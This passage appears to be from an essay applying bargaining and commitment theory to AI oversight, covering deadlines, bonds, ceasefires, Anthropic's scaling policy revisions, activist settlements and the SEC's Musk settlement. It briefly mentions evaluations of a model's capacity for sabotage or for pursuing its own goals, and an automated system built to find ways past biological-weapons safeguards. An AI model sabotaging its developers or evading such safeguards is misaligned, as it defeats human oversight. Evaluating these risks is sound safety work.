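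Schelling pointed out a weakness in commitments that depend on a third person. The seller of the house could offer the person who took the bet a small sum to cancel it. Likewise, if a major investor can waive the board's rule, the executive will negotiate with the investor instead. A rule works better if the person who can waive it is hard to reach or has no reason to agree.

Self-binding is also dangerous, because both sides can do it. If the board has sworn not to reinstate the executive without an investigation, and the executive has sworn not to return under one, they may fail to reach a deal that both would have preferred. A board with a fallback of 5 has a lot to lose from a stalemate. It can reduce the danger by demanding something the executive can give and by leaving the executive a respectable way to agree. When an opponent is ready to make a moderate concession, Schelling advised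 showing them that it is consistent with their earlier position. An executive who has promised never to submit to a trial might accept a review of everyone's conduct, including the board's.

### Deadlines

Overseers often negotiate a reversal under a deadline, such as a market opening or a court ruling. In 2014 and 2015, researchers at Bilkent University in Turkey ran an experiment on the effect of time pressure. Pairs of students negotiated over a salary budget by exchanging offers and messages on a screen, and both got nothing if they failed to agree. One student in each pair had done better in a quiz and could cite an earlier two-to-one division as a precedent, while the other could argue for equal shares.

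| | Ten minutes to agree | Ninety seconds to agree |
|---|---|---|
| Pairs that failed to agree | 4 of 89 (4.5%) | 22 of 70 (31.4%) |
| Average number of proposals per pair | 11.5 | 5.2 |
| Agreements reached in the last five seconds | 31% | 50% |
| Average share of the better performer, where the pair agreed | 59% | 60% |

When the researchers cut the time to 45 seconds, 38% of pairs failed to agree. The students with 90 seconds still had time for several offers, so typing speed alone does not explain the failures. They ran out of time more often than the other group, but their opening demands were about as far apart, and those who agreed made similar concessions.

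For an overseer, the result suggests that a tight deadline makes a collapse more likely without improving the terms. The side with the worse fallback loses more if talks collapse, so a board facing a staff revolt should be wary of announcing that it will decide by Sunday evening. However, the subjects were students rather than directors, and both members of a pair lost everything if time ran out, whereas a deadline outside the laboratory usually hurts one side more.

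Economists have also modelled negotiations in which each side has its own secret deadline. In the model, fully rational bargainers wait until the earlier deadline arrives, and the side that faces it then concedes everything. Neither side makes a serious offer sooner, because doing so would reveal that it was short of time. Real negotiators are rarely so extreme, and many of the students settled early. Still, a board that has to reach a deal before Monday has good reason not to tell the other side.

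### Questions to answer before acting

An overseer can use these models to conduct a short inquiry before it dismisses, pauses or bans anything. It will have to guess many of the numbers, but even a rough ranking can be useful.

**Who can leave, and where would they go?** A board can list the people whose departure would cripple the company, then check how much unvested stock they would lose and whether a rival could hire them immediately, as Microsoft offered to do in 2023. A regulator can ask whether a company could move the restricted work to another jurisdiction and how long that would take.

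The overseer should estimate fallbacks as they will be after the other side responds. On the morning of the dismissal, the hypothetical board has a fallback of 40 and seems likely to get 60 units. If it treats the alternatives as fallbacks and thinks there is an even chance of a staff revolt, it should expect about 41, the average of 60 without a revolt and 22.5 with one.

Leverage depends on which side loses more each day. For a company, the daily losses may be sales, staff or a delayed investment. For a regulator, they may be political support or the weeks left before its legal authority expires. A ban that costs a developer millions a day gives the overseer little leverage if the overseer is losing its political backing even faster. Before acting, the overseer does best to arrange anything that would slow its losses, because the other side will see later preparations as a sign of weakness.

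**What can only the overseer grant?** An agreement creates a surplus to divide only if it gives the two sides something they could not get separately. After the revolt, the hypothetical executive can get 60 units from the rival. The rest has to come from things that need the board's consent, such as a lawful return to the old company, with its contracts and brand. If the rival could supply nearly all of these too, raising the executive's fallback to 95, the surplus would vanish and the board would have nothing to bargain with. The officials whose AI order President Trump revoked in 2025 were in much the same position.

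An overseer can estimate its leverage by listing everything that requires its signature and how the other side might get each item another way. An executive might ask a court to order reinstatement, and a developer might lobby for a new statute. The time and expense of the alternative route limit what the overseer can ask for. If a court would probably lift a ban within two weeks, the regulator can ask for concessions worth two weeks of sales and relief from some legal uncertainty, but not much more.

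Acting can make sense even when the estimate is low. A ban that lasts only a week may be worth imposing if it prevents a serious accident during that week. But if the danger is less urgent, the overseer may have time to find a successor, secure its funding or brief its allies first.

### Where the models break down

Nash assumed that neither side could affect the other's well-being without the other's consent. An executive who telephones the staff or a board that publishes its evidence breaks that assumption. Busch and Wen (1995), in *Perfect Equilibria in a Negotiation Model*, extended Rubinstein's model to disputes in which the two sides' actions determine what each receives while they disagree. They found that such a game can have several equilibria (outcomes from which neither side has reason to depart). The overseer then has to consider a range of possible results instead of the single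 one that Rubinstein's formula gives.

The three models also have only two parties, whereas the dispute at OpenAI involved directors, executives, employees, investors and Microsoft, whose interests only partly overlapped. Schelling noted that agents may care more about reaching an agreement than about how good it is. Investors waiting to complete a deal may push for any settlement, and so may a lawyer whose client wants the matter closed. The board may not act as a single party either. If a settlement needs three votes out of four, the other side can concentrate on the three directors most anxious to end the dispute, however patient the fourth is.

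Nash's bargainers know each other's preferences exactly, but a board may not know how badly an executive wants to return. When preferences are hidden, even a good alternative can hurt the party that has it. Wickelgren, in *The Perverse Effects of Outside Options on Strategic Delay in Bargaining*, considers a seller who does not know how much a buyer values the goods. A reluctant buyer can signal this by delaying, while a keen buyer accepts at once. If the seller can leave and sell on the open market, the reluctant buyer has less room to delay, so delay is a weaker signal. The seller can then no longer rely on keen buyers to accept immediately, and ends up worse off than with no outside option.

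The most serious limit is the assumption that the board can trade safety like money. Nash's own example shows how much this matters. Bill and Jack have no cash and can only swap possessions, so the division of gains depends on what they happen to own. In Nash's solution, Bill gives up a book, a whip, a ball and a bat and gets a pen, a toy and a knife. By the values Nash assigned, Bill gains 12 and Jack gains 5. If those values were sums of money and the two could pay each other, they would move only the goods that the recipient valued at least as much as the owner did, then use cash to split the total gain equally, at 9 each.

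Bargaining for safeguards is closer to barter. A board cannot take 22.5 units of safety, because an investigation either produces a written report or does not. Schelling describes two neighbours who would each give eight hours a week to have a scout troop, but the job of scoutmaster takes ten. Together they value the troop at sixteen hours, but one person has to do all the work, so they may get no troop unless the other neighbour can compensate whoever does it.

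Negotiators can partly get around this by combining issues. *Beyond Dividing the Pie* (Bochet, Khanna and Siegenthaler, 2023) reports a laboratory experiment in which the parties had to agree on both prices and which issues to include in the deal. The parties often found the most valuable set of issues despite lacking information about individual ones, but good agreements depended heavily on being able to negotiate over bundles. More information helped them agree when there was little to gain, though it could also backfire by encouraging them to take risks. A board might therefore do better to discuss reinstatement, the investigation and future appointments together than to settle them one at a time.

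Even a good bundle of concessions may be worth less than it appears, because the other side may break its promises after signing. The people an unsafe model might harm are not part of the negotiation, so a deal that is bad for them can look good unless the overseer counts their losses as its own.

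## Working out which promises will last

A developer that wants a ban lifted today can promise a great deal for next quarter. The overseer has to judge which promises the developer will still have reason to keep once the ban is gone. Some will create a commitment problem, meaning that the developer has reason to make the promise now but will have reason to break it later. Political scientists have studied this problem in wars and economists in supply contracts, and both fields offer rough tests that an overseer can apply before signing.

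### How the problem arises

When the two sides reach a deal, the overseer lifts its restriction at once, but the developer's part, such as an investigation or early access for testers, usually takes months. By the time it falls due, the overseer may have lost its authority, its political backing or its seats on the board, leaving it little recourse if the developer delivers less than it offered. At OpenAI, three of the four directors who dismissed Altman had left the board before the investigation they demanded started. Even a developer that made its promise sincerely may find months later that keeping it has become harder.

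In *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995), James Fearon argued that war harms both sides, so there should usually be some peaceful settlement that both prefer to fighting. He asked why states sometimes fail to reach one. Part of his answer was that a state whose power is growing cannot bind itself not to use that power later. Its rival expects it to reopen any settlement once it is stronger, so the rival may prefer to fight while it still has a chance of winning. This can happen even if both sides are rational and know all the facts.

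Fearon also looked at concessions that shift power. In 1939, the Soviet Union demanded territory from Finland, including islands in the Gulf of Finland. The Finns had reason to fear that giving up the territory would make it easier for the Soviets to demand more, and the two countries went to war. Lifting a safety restriction is a concession of this kind, because it gives the developer what it wanted and takes away the overseer's main means of pressure.

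Robert Powell's *War as a Commitment Problem* (2006) argues that bargaining breaks down when power shifts so far and so fast that the gaining side cannot hand over enough today to make up for what the other is about to lose. If power shifts slowly, the gaining side can compensate the other along the way.

Suppose an overseer could get concessions worth 40 units by holding out today, but only 10 next quarter, when its restriction will be gone. The developer promises to deliver all 40 next quarter. When that time comes, the developer can offer 10 instead, and the overseer will accept because it cannot get more by refusing. The overseer can foresee this, so the promise is worth only 10 to it now. To do as well as it would by holding out, the overseer needs at least 30 units by the time it lifts the restriction, and the other 10 can come next quarter.

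If the developer can hand over only 20 units today, perhaps because the rest is research that nobody has done yet, the overseer can expect 30 in total and should keep the restriction. Both sides may regret this, because the developer would gladly have given 40 to get its product back on sale but cannot bind itself to hand over the rest later.

The overseer can also try to keep its bargaining power. If it keeps a board seat or a legal power that would let it obtain 25 units next quarter instead of 10, the developer needs to deliver only 15 today. The overseer can also sort the developer's offers by when they would be delivered. The developer can appoint someone, make a payment or publish a document before the restriction ends, but it can only promise good conduct afterward. The overseer should value that promise at whatever it could still enforce later.

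### Hold-up

A party can also lose its bargaining position by investing in a deal, a problem economists call hold-up. In *Vertical Integration, Appropriable Rents, and the Competitive Contracting Process* (1978), Benjamin Klein, Robert Crawford and Armen Alchian imagined a printer who installs a press to serve one publisher for $5,500 a day. Running the press costs $1,500, and the remaining $4,000 just covers the investment. The next-best customer would pay only $3,500. Once the press is in place, the publisher can cut what it pays to slightly more than $3,500, and the printer will have to accept, losing almost $2,000 a day. A printer who foresees this may never install the press.

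An overseer may face hold-up after a reversal. For example, a government testing team might hire specialists and build tools for one company's models. If the company then threatens to withdraw access, the team may agree to gentler tests to avoid wasting its investment. A developer can also face hold-up if it spends months building a safeguard to a regulator's specification and the regulator then asks for another before lifting the ban. A developer that expects this will offer less, so an overseer can gain by binding itself to a written list of conditions.

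Klein and his colleagues' best-known example was General Motors' purchase of its supplier Fisher Body, which they attributed to hold-up. Ronald Coase later disputed their account, so the example supports their conclusion less well than their reasoning does. They thought that two parties who remain separate could prevent hold-up either with a contract that a court will enforce or by threatening to withdraw future business.

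### Bonds and penalties

Rulers once exchanged hostages to guarantee treaties. Oliver Williamson argued in *Credible Commitments* (1983) that businesses do something similar when one side puts up an asset it will lose if it abandons the deal. For an overseer, the equivalent is a bond, something of value that the developer loses if it breaks its promise.

The bond has to be larger than the gain from breaking the promise, because the developer may not be caught. Suppose a developer would gain 50 units by releasing a model before an agreed test is complete. The overseer has a 0.6 chance of catching the breach, and the developer forfeits a bond of 40 if caught. The expected penalty is 0.6 × 40, or 24, so the developer gains 26 on average by breaking its promise. To deter it, the bond B must satisfy 0.6 × B > 50, so B must be more than about 83.

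| Chance that the developer has to pay | Smallest bond if it keeps the gain of 50 | Smallest bond if it must also give up the gain |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | About 56 | About 6 |
| 0.6 | About 83 | About 33 |
| 0.3 | About 167 | About 117 |

Better monitoring alone cannot make a penalty of 40 large enough, since a developer that was certain to pay it would still keep 10. But if the developer also had to give up its gain whenever the overseer caught it, the same penalty would be enough at a detection rate of 0.6. For example, a settlement might require the company to withdraw the model and hand over the revenue. Some gains cannot be taken back, such as a lead over a rival or knowledge from a forbidden training run.

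The chance in the table is the chance that the developer actually pays. If the overseer catches 60% of breaches but its successor enforces the penalty in only half of those cases, that chance is 0.3, and the smallest bond doubles to about 167. A political appointee who expects to leave office soon should therefore ask for a bond that somebody else can collect.

Williamson also warned that whoever holds a hostage may be tempted to keep it. If an overseer's budget grows whenever a developer forfeits a bond, the developer will reasonably suspect the overseer of looking for breaches. The best pledge is therefore worth a lot to the party giving it but little to the party holding it. A forfeited bond might go to an unrelated charity, with a neutral person deciding whether a breach occurred.

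The calculation assumes that everyone at the developer faces the same incentives. If executives earn bonuses from an early release while shareholders pay the penalty, a bond that looks large enough to deter the company may not deter the executives who make the decision. An executive's own unvested shares might be a better pledge, even if they are worth less than a bond the company could post.

### The value of future dealings

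Many people keep promises without any bond because they expect to need the other side again. A developer with a good record may get quicker approvals, government contracts or recruits who care about safety. Suppose these benefits are worth v each quarter, and δ again measures the developer's patience, now from one quarter to the next. If a proven breach would end the benefits for good, the developer has this much to lose:

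F = δv / (1 − δ)

If v is 5 units and δ is 0.95, F is 95. This is more than the 83 the developer needs to have at stake, so the developer should keep its promise without a bond. If δ is 0.9, F is only 45, and the overseer needs a bond of about 38 to cover the difference.

If both sides know when their dealings will end, the developer has no future benefits to protect in the last quarter, so the overseer should expect a breach. If the overseer would then stop cooperating whatever happens, the developer has nothing to protect in the quarter before either, and the same reasoning can lead to breaches all the way back to the first quarter. An open-ended arrangement avoids this, as does a bond that the developer gets back only after the final check.

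Reputation also works badly when the people involved are replaced. The directors who left OpenAI's board had no further business with Altman, so he had little to gain from keeping their goodwill. A regulator may have the opposite problem, because it must keep dealing with a company that has let it down. A single breach may also be worth more than any plausible later benefits of keeping the promise, for instance if it puts a developer ahead of all its rivals.

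### Evidence from ceasefires

Ceasefires are a useful test of whether written terms help, because both sides have strong reasons to cheat and no court can make them comply. In *Scraps of Paper?* (2003), Virginia Page Fortna studied 48 ceasefires in wars between states after the Second World War. She recorded what each pair of enemies had agreed to and how long the peace lasted. She used hazard analysis, a statistical method for estimating how various conditions change the risk of renewed war at any given time. The method can include ceasefires still holding when the study ended.

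Peace lasted longer under stronger agreements. Demilitarised zones, peacekeepers, explicit guarantees from outside powers and joint commissions for settling disputes all seemed to help. These measures give an attacker more to lose, make an attack harder to hide, or stop an accident from growing into a war. The theory predicts that such terms matter more than a bare declaration of peaceful intent.

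Strong agreements may be followed by longer peace only because enemies who are ready for peace find them easier to sign. Fortna controlled for features that affect the chances of peace, including how decisively the war ended, how deadly it was and how the two sides compared in strength. Stronger agreements still went with longer peace, but no control can fully capture how much a government wants to stop fighting. The bias could also run the other way, since enemies who trust each other least have the most reason to insist on buffer zones and monitors.

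Suzanne Werner and Amy Yuen were more sceptical of strong terms. In *Making and Keeping Peace* (2005), they found that ceasefires were significantly more likely to fail if outsiders had pressed the two sides to stop before the fighting showed which was stronger. If investors rush to settle a safety dispute over a weekend, the settlement may have the same weakness, because one side can leave believing it would have won and look for a chance to reopen the terms.

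Fortna's result is encouraging for an overseer because it is evidence that an agreement's terms can matter. It is less useful as a guide to which terms an AI agreement needs. A sample of 48 wars is too small to isolate the effect of any single term, especially as strong agreements tend to contain several at once, and keeping peace at a border is very different from overseeing a software company.

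### Anthropic's pause commitment

Anthropic wrote its Responsible Scaling Policy voluntarily, not as a concession to an overseer, but the timing was similar. The company gained trust from recruits and outside observers as soon as it published the policy in 2023, and would have to make sacrifices to keep its promises only if its models became dangerous faster than its safeguards improved.

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) describes the policy as "a public commitment not to train or deploy" models capable of catastrophic harm without measures that keep the risk acceptable. The company grouped its safeguards into AI Safety Levels (ASLs), and a model that crossed a capability threshold required the next level.

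Williams and Freund explain that even the original policy allowed Anthropic to loosen its restrictions in an "extreme emergency", such as a reckless rival being about to cause a global catastrophe. The second version went further, and under it Anthropic might lower its safeguards if another developer passed a threshold, or was about to, without equivalent ones. In that case, Anthropic would acknowledge the overall risk and press the US government to regulate.

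Anthropic also relaxed some of the details as it began to apply them. In October 2024, it disclosed that it had finished a round of tests three days late, and it extended the interval between rounds from three months to six, arguing that rushed testing produced worse results. In May 2025, the month it first activated the ASL-3 safeguards, it narrowed the security standard to exclude sophisticated insiders. It reasoned that the main danger came from large numbers of people using an unguarded model, not from a few employees who might steal one. Both explanations are plausible, but both changes loosened a requirement at about the time it became burdensome.

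By early 2026, a much heavier commitment was close to taking effect. Under the old policy, once a model could do the work of an entry-level AI researcher, Anthropic would have had to make an "affirmative case" that it had dealt with the risk of the model pursuing goals of its own. On 10 February, the company decided that Claude Opus 4.6 had not reached this threshold, though it admitted that ruling this out was becoming harder and more subjective than it would like. It published a report on the model's capacity for sabotage anyway, as it had promised. Two weeks later, version 3.0 of the policy abolished the threshold.

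### Version 3.0 and its successors

The new policy separates what Anthropic will do alone from what it thinks the whole industry should do.

| | Before February 2026 | Version 3.0 |
|---|---|---|
| Pausing | Wait if safeguards fall behind capabilities, subject to the escape clause | Delay highly capable models if Anthropic has a clear lead, or if all relevant rivals can show strong safeguards and Anthropic has yet to match them |
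| Defence against theft by states | A commitment, though a loosely defined one | A recommendation to the industry |
| Threshold for AI research | A model that can do an entry-level researcher's job | A model that could compress two years of AI progress into one |
| Existing ASL-3 safeguards | In force | Still in force, whatever rivals do |
| Public reporting | Reports tied mainly to particular models | A Risk Report every three to six months, covering some internal models too |
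| Future safety work | Requirements for higher ASLs | A Frontier Safety Roadmap of public goals that are "not hard commitments" |

The two remaining duties to delay are weaker than they look. Anthropic decides for itself whether it has a clear lead, and its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) acknowledges that the company will often lack the information to tell whether either condition applies. The promise to try to match a rival's better safeguards does not oblige Anthropic to delay.

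Some of the new procedures do involve other people. If Anthropic justifies going ahead partly by citing risks that other developers already create, its board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust must both approve the Risk Report. According to Anthropic (2026), the Trust is an independent body that works to hold the company to its mission, and its members own no shares in the company. Anthropic must also get an outside review when a report covers a highly capable model and omits too much for readers to judge its conclusions.

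Anthropic revised the policy four more times by July.

| Version | Effective date | Main changes |
|---|---|---|
| 3.1 | 2 April 2026 | Clarified the AI research threshold, and stated that Anthropic remains free to pause when the policy does not require it |
| 3.2 | 29 April 2026 | Gave the Trust powers over outside review and a right to regular briefings |
| 3.3 | 26 May 2026 | Redefined the threshold for new kinds of chemical and biological weapons, and changed the rules for updates between Risk Reports |
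| 3.4 | 8 July 2026 | Redefined the AI research threshold again, required public notice of redactions, and reduced the number of staff guaranteed an unredacted report |

The Trust gained the most from these revisions. Under version 3.0, Anthropic only had to consult the Trust on its choice of outside reviewers. Since version 3.2, Anthropic has needed the Trust's approval for that choice, and the Trust can demand an outside review of all or part of a Risk Report even when the policy does not otherwise require one.

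Other changes gave the company more room. Version 3.0 promised the full Risk Report to all staff with regular security clearance. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) guarantees it to at least 200 employees and gives the rest a lightly redacted copy. The company cited its rapid growth and the sensitivity of some material. The redefinition of the AI research threshold probably matters more, because mandatory outside review and both duties to delay depend on it. Under version 3.4, a model does not cross the threshold if AI tools greatly speed up research but overall progress stays steady because other sources of progress slow down. Anthropic says the threshold has been difficult to define, which is believable, but the company has now rewritten the trigger for its strictest remaining duties twice in less than five months.

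Anthropic has kept several of the smaller promises. By April it had launched the ambitious security research projects on its Roadmap, and in August it published another Risk Report. It also set a goal of building an automated system that could find ways past its biological-weapons safeguards at least as well as all the participants in its public bug bounty programme combined. According to Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026), it completed this goal in October, almost three months early. Anthropic gave up far less to keep these promises than it would in a long pause, and it both set the goals and judged whether it had met them.

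### Karnofsky's defence and the critics

Anthropic's official argument for the change was that pausing alone would leave less careful rivals in the lead. In version 3.0, it says that a situation in which a reckless rival forces its decision "has not yet arisen" but is likely enough to prepare for.

Holden Karnofsky, who led the rewrite, gave a different emphasis in a personal post, *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026). He says the rewrite was mainly meant to correct design flaws. He had helped develop the idea of such policies in 2023 with METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems. He says they wanted to push companies to work harder on safeguards, try out practices that regulators could later adopt, and build agreement about the risks. According to him, a voluntary pause without regulation was never a core goal.

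Karnofsky says the old policy worked when its targets were demanding but achievable. Making models resistant to jailbreaks required cooperation from many busy teams, and he believes Anthropic would not have managed it without something like the policy. The next level of safeguards had the opposite effect because it seemed to require protection against state-backed hackers, perhaps within two years. Karnofsky saw no way to achieve this without pausing development, potentially for years, or doing something nearly as drastic. Staff had to choose between desperate long shots and ordinary improvements that would not meet the standard.

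Karnofsky also doubts that a pause would have persuaded anyone. Anthropic turned on its ASL-3 safeguards in May 2025 because it could no longer make a good enough case that the risk of helping novices build weapons was low. More than nine months later, it still had no compelling evidence that the risk was high. Karnofsky expects such uncertainty to last a long time, and a company that stopped alone during it would seem to be raising a false alarm. He does not rule out a pause in other circumstances, but he objects to promising one in advance. He thinks it should be hard for a company to drop a sound policy without a good reason, but that revising a policy should not be hard in itself.

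Critics mostly accept that Anthropic should not have kept an unworkable rule, but they object that people had relied on it. thezvi, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, argues that Anthropic was right to be open about the change but still broke promises, and made it harder for governments and other companies to trust such commitments. Oliver Habryka, who runs the online forum LessWrong, says Anthropic employees told him more than a dozen times that the policy bound the company even if it later wanted to back out. When one sceptic complained that the conditions for a pause were vague, Evan Hubinger, a researcher at Anthropic, replied that they "are very clear" and that the sceptic could not have read the policy. Hubinger has since said that he was describing the conditions as they stood, not predicting that they would never change.

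Karnofsky points out that Anthropic could always revise the policy, but concedes that it was easy to mistake for a binding promise and that Anthropic was responsible for that impression. The escape clause is not a complete answer to the critics, because it allowed Anthropic to lower its safeguards after a rival had moved first. The company is now willing to cross a dangerous threshold before anyone else does, as thezvi notes. Williams and Freund worried less about losing the commitment because they had never thought a pause likely.

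The critics might yet prove too pessimistic about Anthropic's conduct. In the same post, thezvi promised to admit error publicly if Anthropic ever paused for an extended period at significant cost. In November 2026, the company delayed its next model and added a 14-day wait before using new models to improve later ones. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) describes the company's recent measures as voluntary first steps that it hopes to formalise over time. Even a long and expensive delay would not show that Anthropic's leaders were bound to stop against their own judgement, only that they were willing to stop when they thought it wise.

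### Why reputation was not enough

The bond calculation helps to explain why the pause commitment lapsed. If Karnofsky is right that compliance might have meant stopping for years, breaking the promise was worth an enormous amount to a company competing at the frontier. Anthropic stood to lose some goodwill, and it could expect to keep much of that by explaining its reasons and offering substitutes. No plausible improvement in monitoring would have closed the gap between the gain and the loss, because Anthropic announced the change itself and recorded it in a public changelog.

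The calculation also leaves out Anthropic's option to amend the rule instead of breaking it. Under version 3.0, the chief executive and the officer responsible for the policy propose changes, and the board approves them after consulting the Trust. A bond attached to the policy would have been useless unless it also covered amendments, since the company could have removed the duty the day before it fell due.

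An overseer negotiating a similar promise should therefore look for the amendment clause first. Anthropic could, for instance, have required the Trust's consent for any change that weakened the policy, as it now needs the Trust's approval for outside reviewers. Such a veto would slow the correction of real mistakes, and the trustees might have agreed with Karnofsky and approved version 3.0 anyway. thezvi has little faith in the Trust because of its membership and Anthropic's past actions. But Anthropic would at least have had to persuade people with no shares in the company, and the Trust could have asked for something in return.

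## Choosing the conditions to ask for

An overseer can ask for only as much as its leverage allows, so it has to choose its conditions. OpenAI's departing directors used their leverage to negotiate over board seats and an investigation, and got nothing for the company's safety research. Shareholders, securities regulators and legislators have made similar choices, and their experience gives some idea of which terms are easy to obtain and which lead to years of argument.

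### Five kinds of condition

Most conditions fall into five kinds. The first is information, such as test results, written reports and access for inspectors. The second is the appointment or removal of particular people, such as a board member or the head of safety. The third is approval rights, which require the developer to get somebody's consent before it acts, for instance before it releases a model. The fourth is limits on activity, which forbid something outright, such as training a model above a certain size. The fifth is money, which includes fines, research funding and bonds.

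| Kind | Speed of delivery | How easily others see a breach | How easily the developer can undo it | Cost to the developer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Information | Days for existing documents, months for an investigation | A missing report is obvious, but a misleading one is not | Impossible once published, but easy for future reports | Usually low, unless it reveals misconduct or trade secrets |
| People in posts | Days | At once, if the appointment is public | Fairly easy after the first term, or sooner by adding other members | Low at first, then uncertain |
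| Approval rights | In force at signing, but untested until the first request | Hard, if the developer decides what needs approval | Easy, if the developer can amend the rule | Delays and occasional refusals |
| Limits on activity | At once | Easy for a product on sale, hard for an internal training run | Easy, because the developer only has to resume | Often very high |
| Money or bonds | Days | At once for a missed payment | Hard once someone else holds the money | A known sum |

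Information is the only item on the list that a developer can't take back, provided someone outside the company has it in writing. WilmerHale gave its briefings on Altman's dismissal orally, which left outsiders with very little written information.

Appointing people, such as directors, is useful because they can respond to events that nobody foresaw. A limit on model size may be obsolete within a year, but a competent director can ask about whatever the company is building by then. However, a director may be outnumbered, poorly informed or won over by colleagues, so conditions often work better in pairs, such as appointing a director and giving them the right to see test results.

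### What activist shareholders ask for

An activist shareholder, usually a hedge fund, buys part of a company and presses it to change. If the directors refuse, the activist can start a proxy fight, in which it nominates its own candidates and asks the other shareholders to elect them. Many activists settle before the vote. Like an overseer negotiating a reversal, they have to get what they want before they call off the threat.

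In *Dancing with Activists*, Bebchuk, Brav and colleagues (2019) collected data on 3,012 hedge fund campaigns launched between 2000 and 2013. Of these, 399 ended in a settlement and 137 in a contested vote. The share ending in a settlement rose from 3% of campaigns launched in 2000 to 21% of those launched in 2013.

Activists generally want a company to replace its chief executive, sell a division or pay more to shareholders, but very few settlements require any of these things.

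| Term | Share of the 399 settlements |
|---|---|
| Any change to the board | 85.7% |
| New directors | 84% |
| Departure of existing directors | 37.6% |
| Any direct action, such as a sale or the chief executive's departure | 8.3% |
| Departure of the chief executive | 5.3% |
| Sale or merger of the company | 2.5% |

Third Point's fight with the auction house Sotheby's was typical. The hedge fund wanted the chief executive removed, but in May 2014, the day before the shareholder vote, it settled for three board seats and he kept his job. Six months later he stepped down "by mutual agreement", and the company later appointed a new chairman and announced a plan to return money to investors.

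Bebchuk and colleagues give three reasons why activists accept board seats instead of specific decisions. First, some decisions are impossible to write into a contract. Nobody can specify a good sale before a buyer has made an offer, and a court could not easily judge whether a new chief executive was the best available. Second, directors find it less humiliating to change course a few months later than to surrender in a public document. Third, the activist may not know enough to be sure its plan is right, in which case it is better off putting people it trusts on the board to find out.

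The evidence for the second and third reasons is suggestive. Settlements were more likely to remove directors immediately when the board had more members over 70, who presumably worry less about their next job. But boards with many old directors may also be the ones activists most want to break up. Settlements were less likely to require direct action at companies with volatile cash flows, which the researchers used as a sign that outsiders would find the company hard to assess.

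All three reasons apply to AI safety. An overseer cannot specify the right safeguards for a model that does not exist yet, the overseer usually knows less than the developer, and the developer's executives do not want to look beaten.

The changes activist investors wanted often followed a settlement. About 12% of chief executives left each year before a settlement and 28% in the year after, compared with 11% at similar companies that no activist had targeted. Payouts to shareholders also rose in the year of the settlement, and companies' market values rose relative to their assets. There was little sign of a lasting improvement in profitability.

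These figures do not prove that the new directors caused the changes. Activists win settlements mainly when they have a good chance of winning a vote, and a board facing a strong opponent might have replaced its chief executive anyway. The researchers tried to separate the settlement's effect from the campaign's and still found an increase in departures. They also found similar increases after contested votes, so activists who settled may have got much the same result more cheaply.

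An overseer should expect less from board seats than a hedge fund does. The average hedge fund settlement added 1.79 directors to a board of eight or nine, so the newcomers had to persuade other directors to get their way. This was easier because shareholders could vote against directors who ignored the newcomers, and everyone could see when the share price fell. At a nonprofit such as the one that controlled OpenAI in 2023, the directors chose their own successors, and safety has no daily measure like a share price. An overseer that asks for seats there also needs to fix the size of the board and the length of the appointments, which the OpenAI agreement left open.

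### What the activist gives up

In return for board seats, nearly every activist accepts a standstill clause, a promise to stop trying to influence the company's control or policies for a set period. One version bars the activist from buying more voting shares. Another bars campaigning, such as seeking extra seats or asking shareholders for their votes. The clause may end on a fixed date or when an agreed condition no longer holds.

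The activist gives up its main threat only temporarily, and its directors are already on the board when the standstill begins. It also keeps its shares, so it can campaign again later if the company disappoints it, whereas an overseer that disbands or resigns as part of the deal loses that option.

A developer negotiating a reversal is likely to ask for something similar, such as a promise not to sue, reimpose the restriction or criticise the company in public. An overseer can reasonably make such a promise about past conduct that it already understands. It should be much more reluctant to promise inaction over dangers it has not yet discovered, and a public regulator may have no legal power to do so. Similarly, under company law, directors cannot irrevocably promise to recommend a sale, because they must remain free to reject it if it would be bad for shareholders. An overseer could likewise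 reserve the right to act on new evidence of danger, and have its promise lapse as soon as the developer misses one of its own deadlines.

### The SEC's settlement with Musk and Tesla

On 7 August 2018, Elon Musk, chairman and chief executive of the carmaker Tesla, tweeted that he could take the company private at $420 a share and had secured the funding. In late September, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates American financial markets, sued him for fraud, alleging that he had not discussed the price with any potential backer. Dunlop (2018) reported in *Elon Musk to resign as chair of Tesla board but remain CEO* that Musk could be barred from serving as an officer or director of any public company. A bar would have forced him out of both jobs.

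Musk and Tesla settled with the SEC two days after it filed its case, according to AP's *Tesla and Elon Musk to pay $40 million to settle SEC case* (2018). Musk had blocked an earlier offer. By the time he accepted one, Tesla's shares had fallen 14% and the terms were worse for him and the company, as Laursen (2018) explained in *Tesla Had a Generous Offer to End the SEC Probe*. The lawsuit had shown that the SEC was willing to act and given investors a sense of what a long fight would cost.

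The SEC gave up its attempt to remove Musk as chief executive. It had not yet proved its case, so it gave up only a chance of barring him from the role. In exchange, it obtained four main terms, which it listed when it announced the deal (SEC, 2018).

| Term | Kind | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Musk gives up the chairmanship for at least three years | People | Robyn Denholm became chair in November 2018 |
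| Tesla appoints two new independent directors | People | Larry Ellison and Kathleen Wilson-Thompson joined in December 2018 |
| Musk and Tesla pay $20 million each | Money | Both paid, and the money was set aside for harmed investors |
| Tesla oversees Musk's communications through a committee of independent directors and new controls | Approval right | Musk and the SEC were in dispute over it, on and off, until 2024 |

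A court filing in October 2018 also bound Musk personally to "mandatory procedures", according to *Elon Musk and the SEC Reach a Deal* (Corbett, 2018). He had to get approval before publishing anything that contained, or reasonably could contain, information important to Tesla's shareholders. In February 2019 he tweeted, without approval, that Tesla would make around 500,000 cars that year, and corrected himself a few hours later. The SEC asked the court to hold him in contempt. Musk replied that the tweet contained nothing new and had not needed approval.

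The judge told the two sides to negotiate a solution. In April 2019 they replaced the general standard with a list of topics that Musk needed a securities lawyer's consent to write about, including Tesla's finances, production figures and possible mergers. The list made it much harder for him to argue that a tweet fell outside the rule.

Three years later Musk tried to end the arrangement. He argued that he had signed under pressure and that the rule violated his right to free speech. A trial judge rejected these arguments in April 2022, an appeals court agreed in May 2023, and the Supreme Court declined to hear the case in April 2024.

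The terms that Tesla and Musk carried out without a court fight each required a single public act by a set date. The approval rule applied every time Musk wrote a message, and its original wording let him decide whether the message needed approval. The rule survived, but the SEC had to defend it for years. An overseer that wants an approval right can avoid some of this trouble by listing the decisions that need consent and having someone other than the developer settle doubtful cases.

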